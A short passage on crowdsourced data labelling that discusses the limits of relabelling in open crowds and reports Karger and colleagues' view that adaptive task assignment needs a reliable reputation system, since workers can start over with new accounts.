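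Relabelling can't make up for the open crowd's small workloads. Karger and colleagues conclude that adaptive assignment needs a reliable reputation system to reach its potential. They also warn that nobody can stop a worker from starting over with a new account. Starting over is easier in an open crowd than in a team whose members the developer knows.
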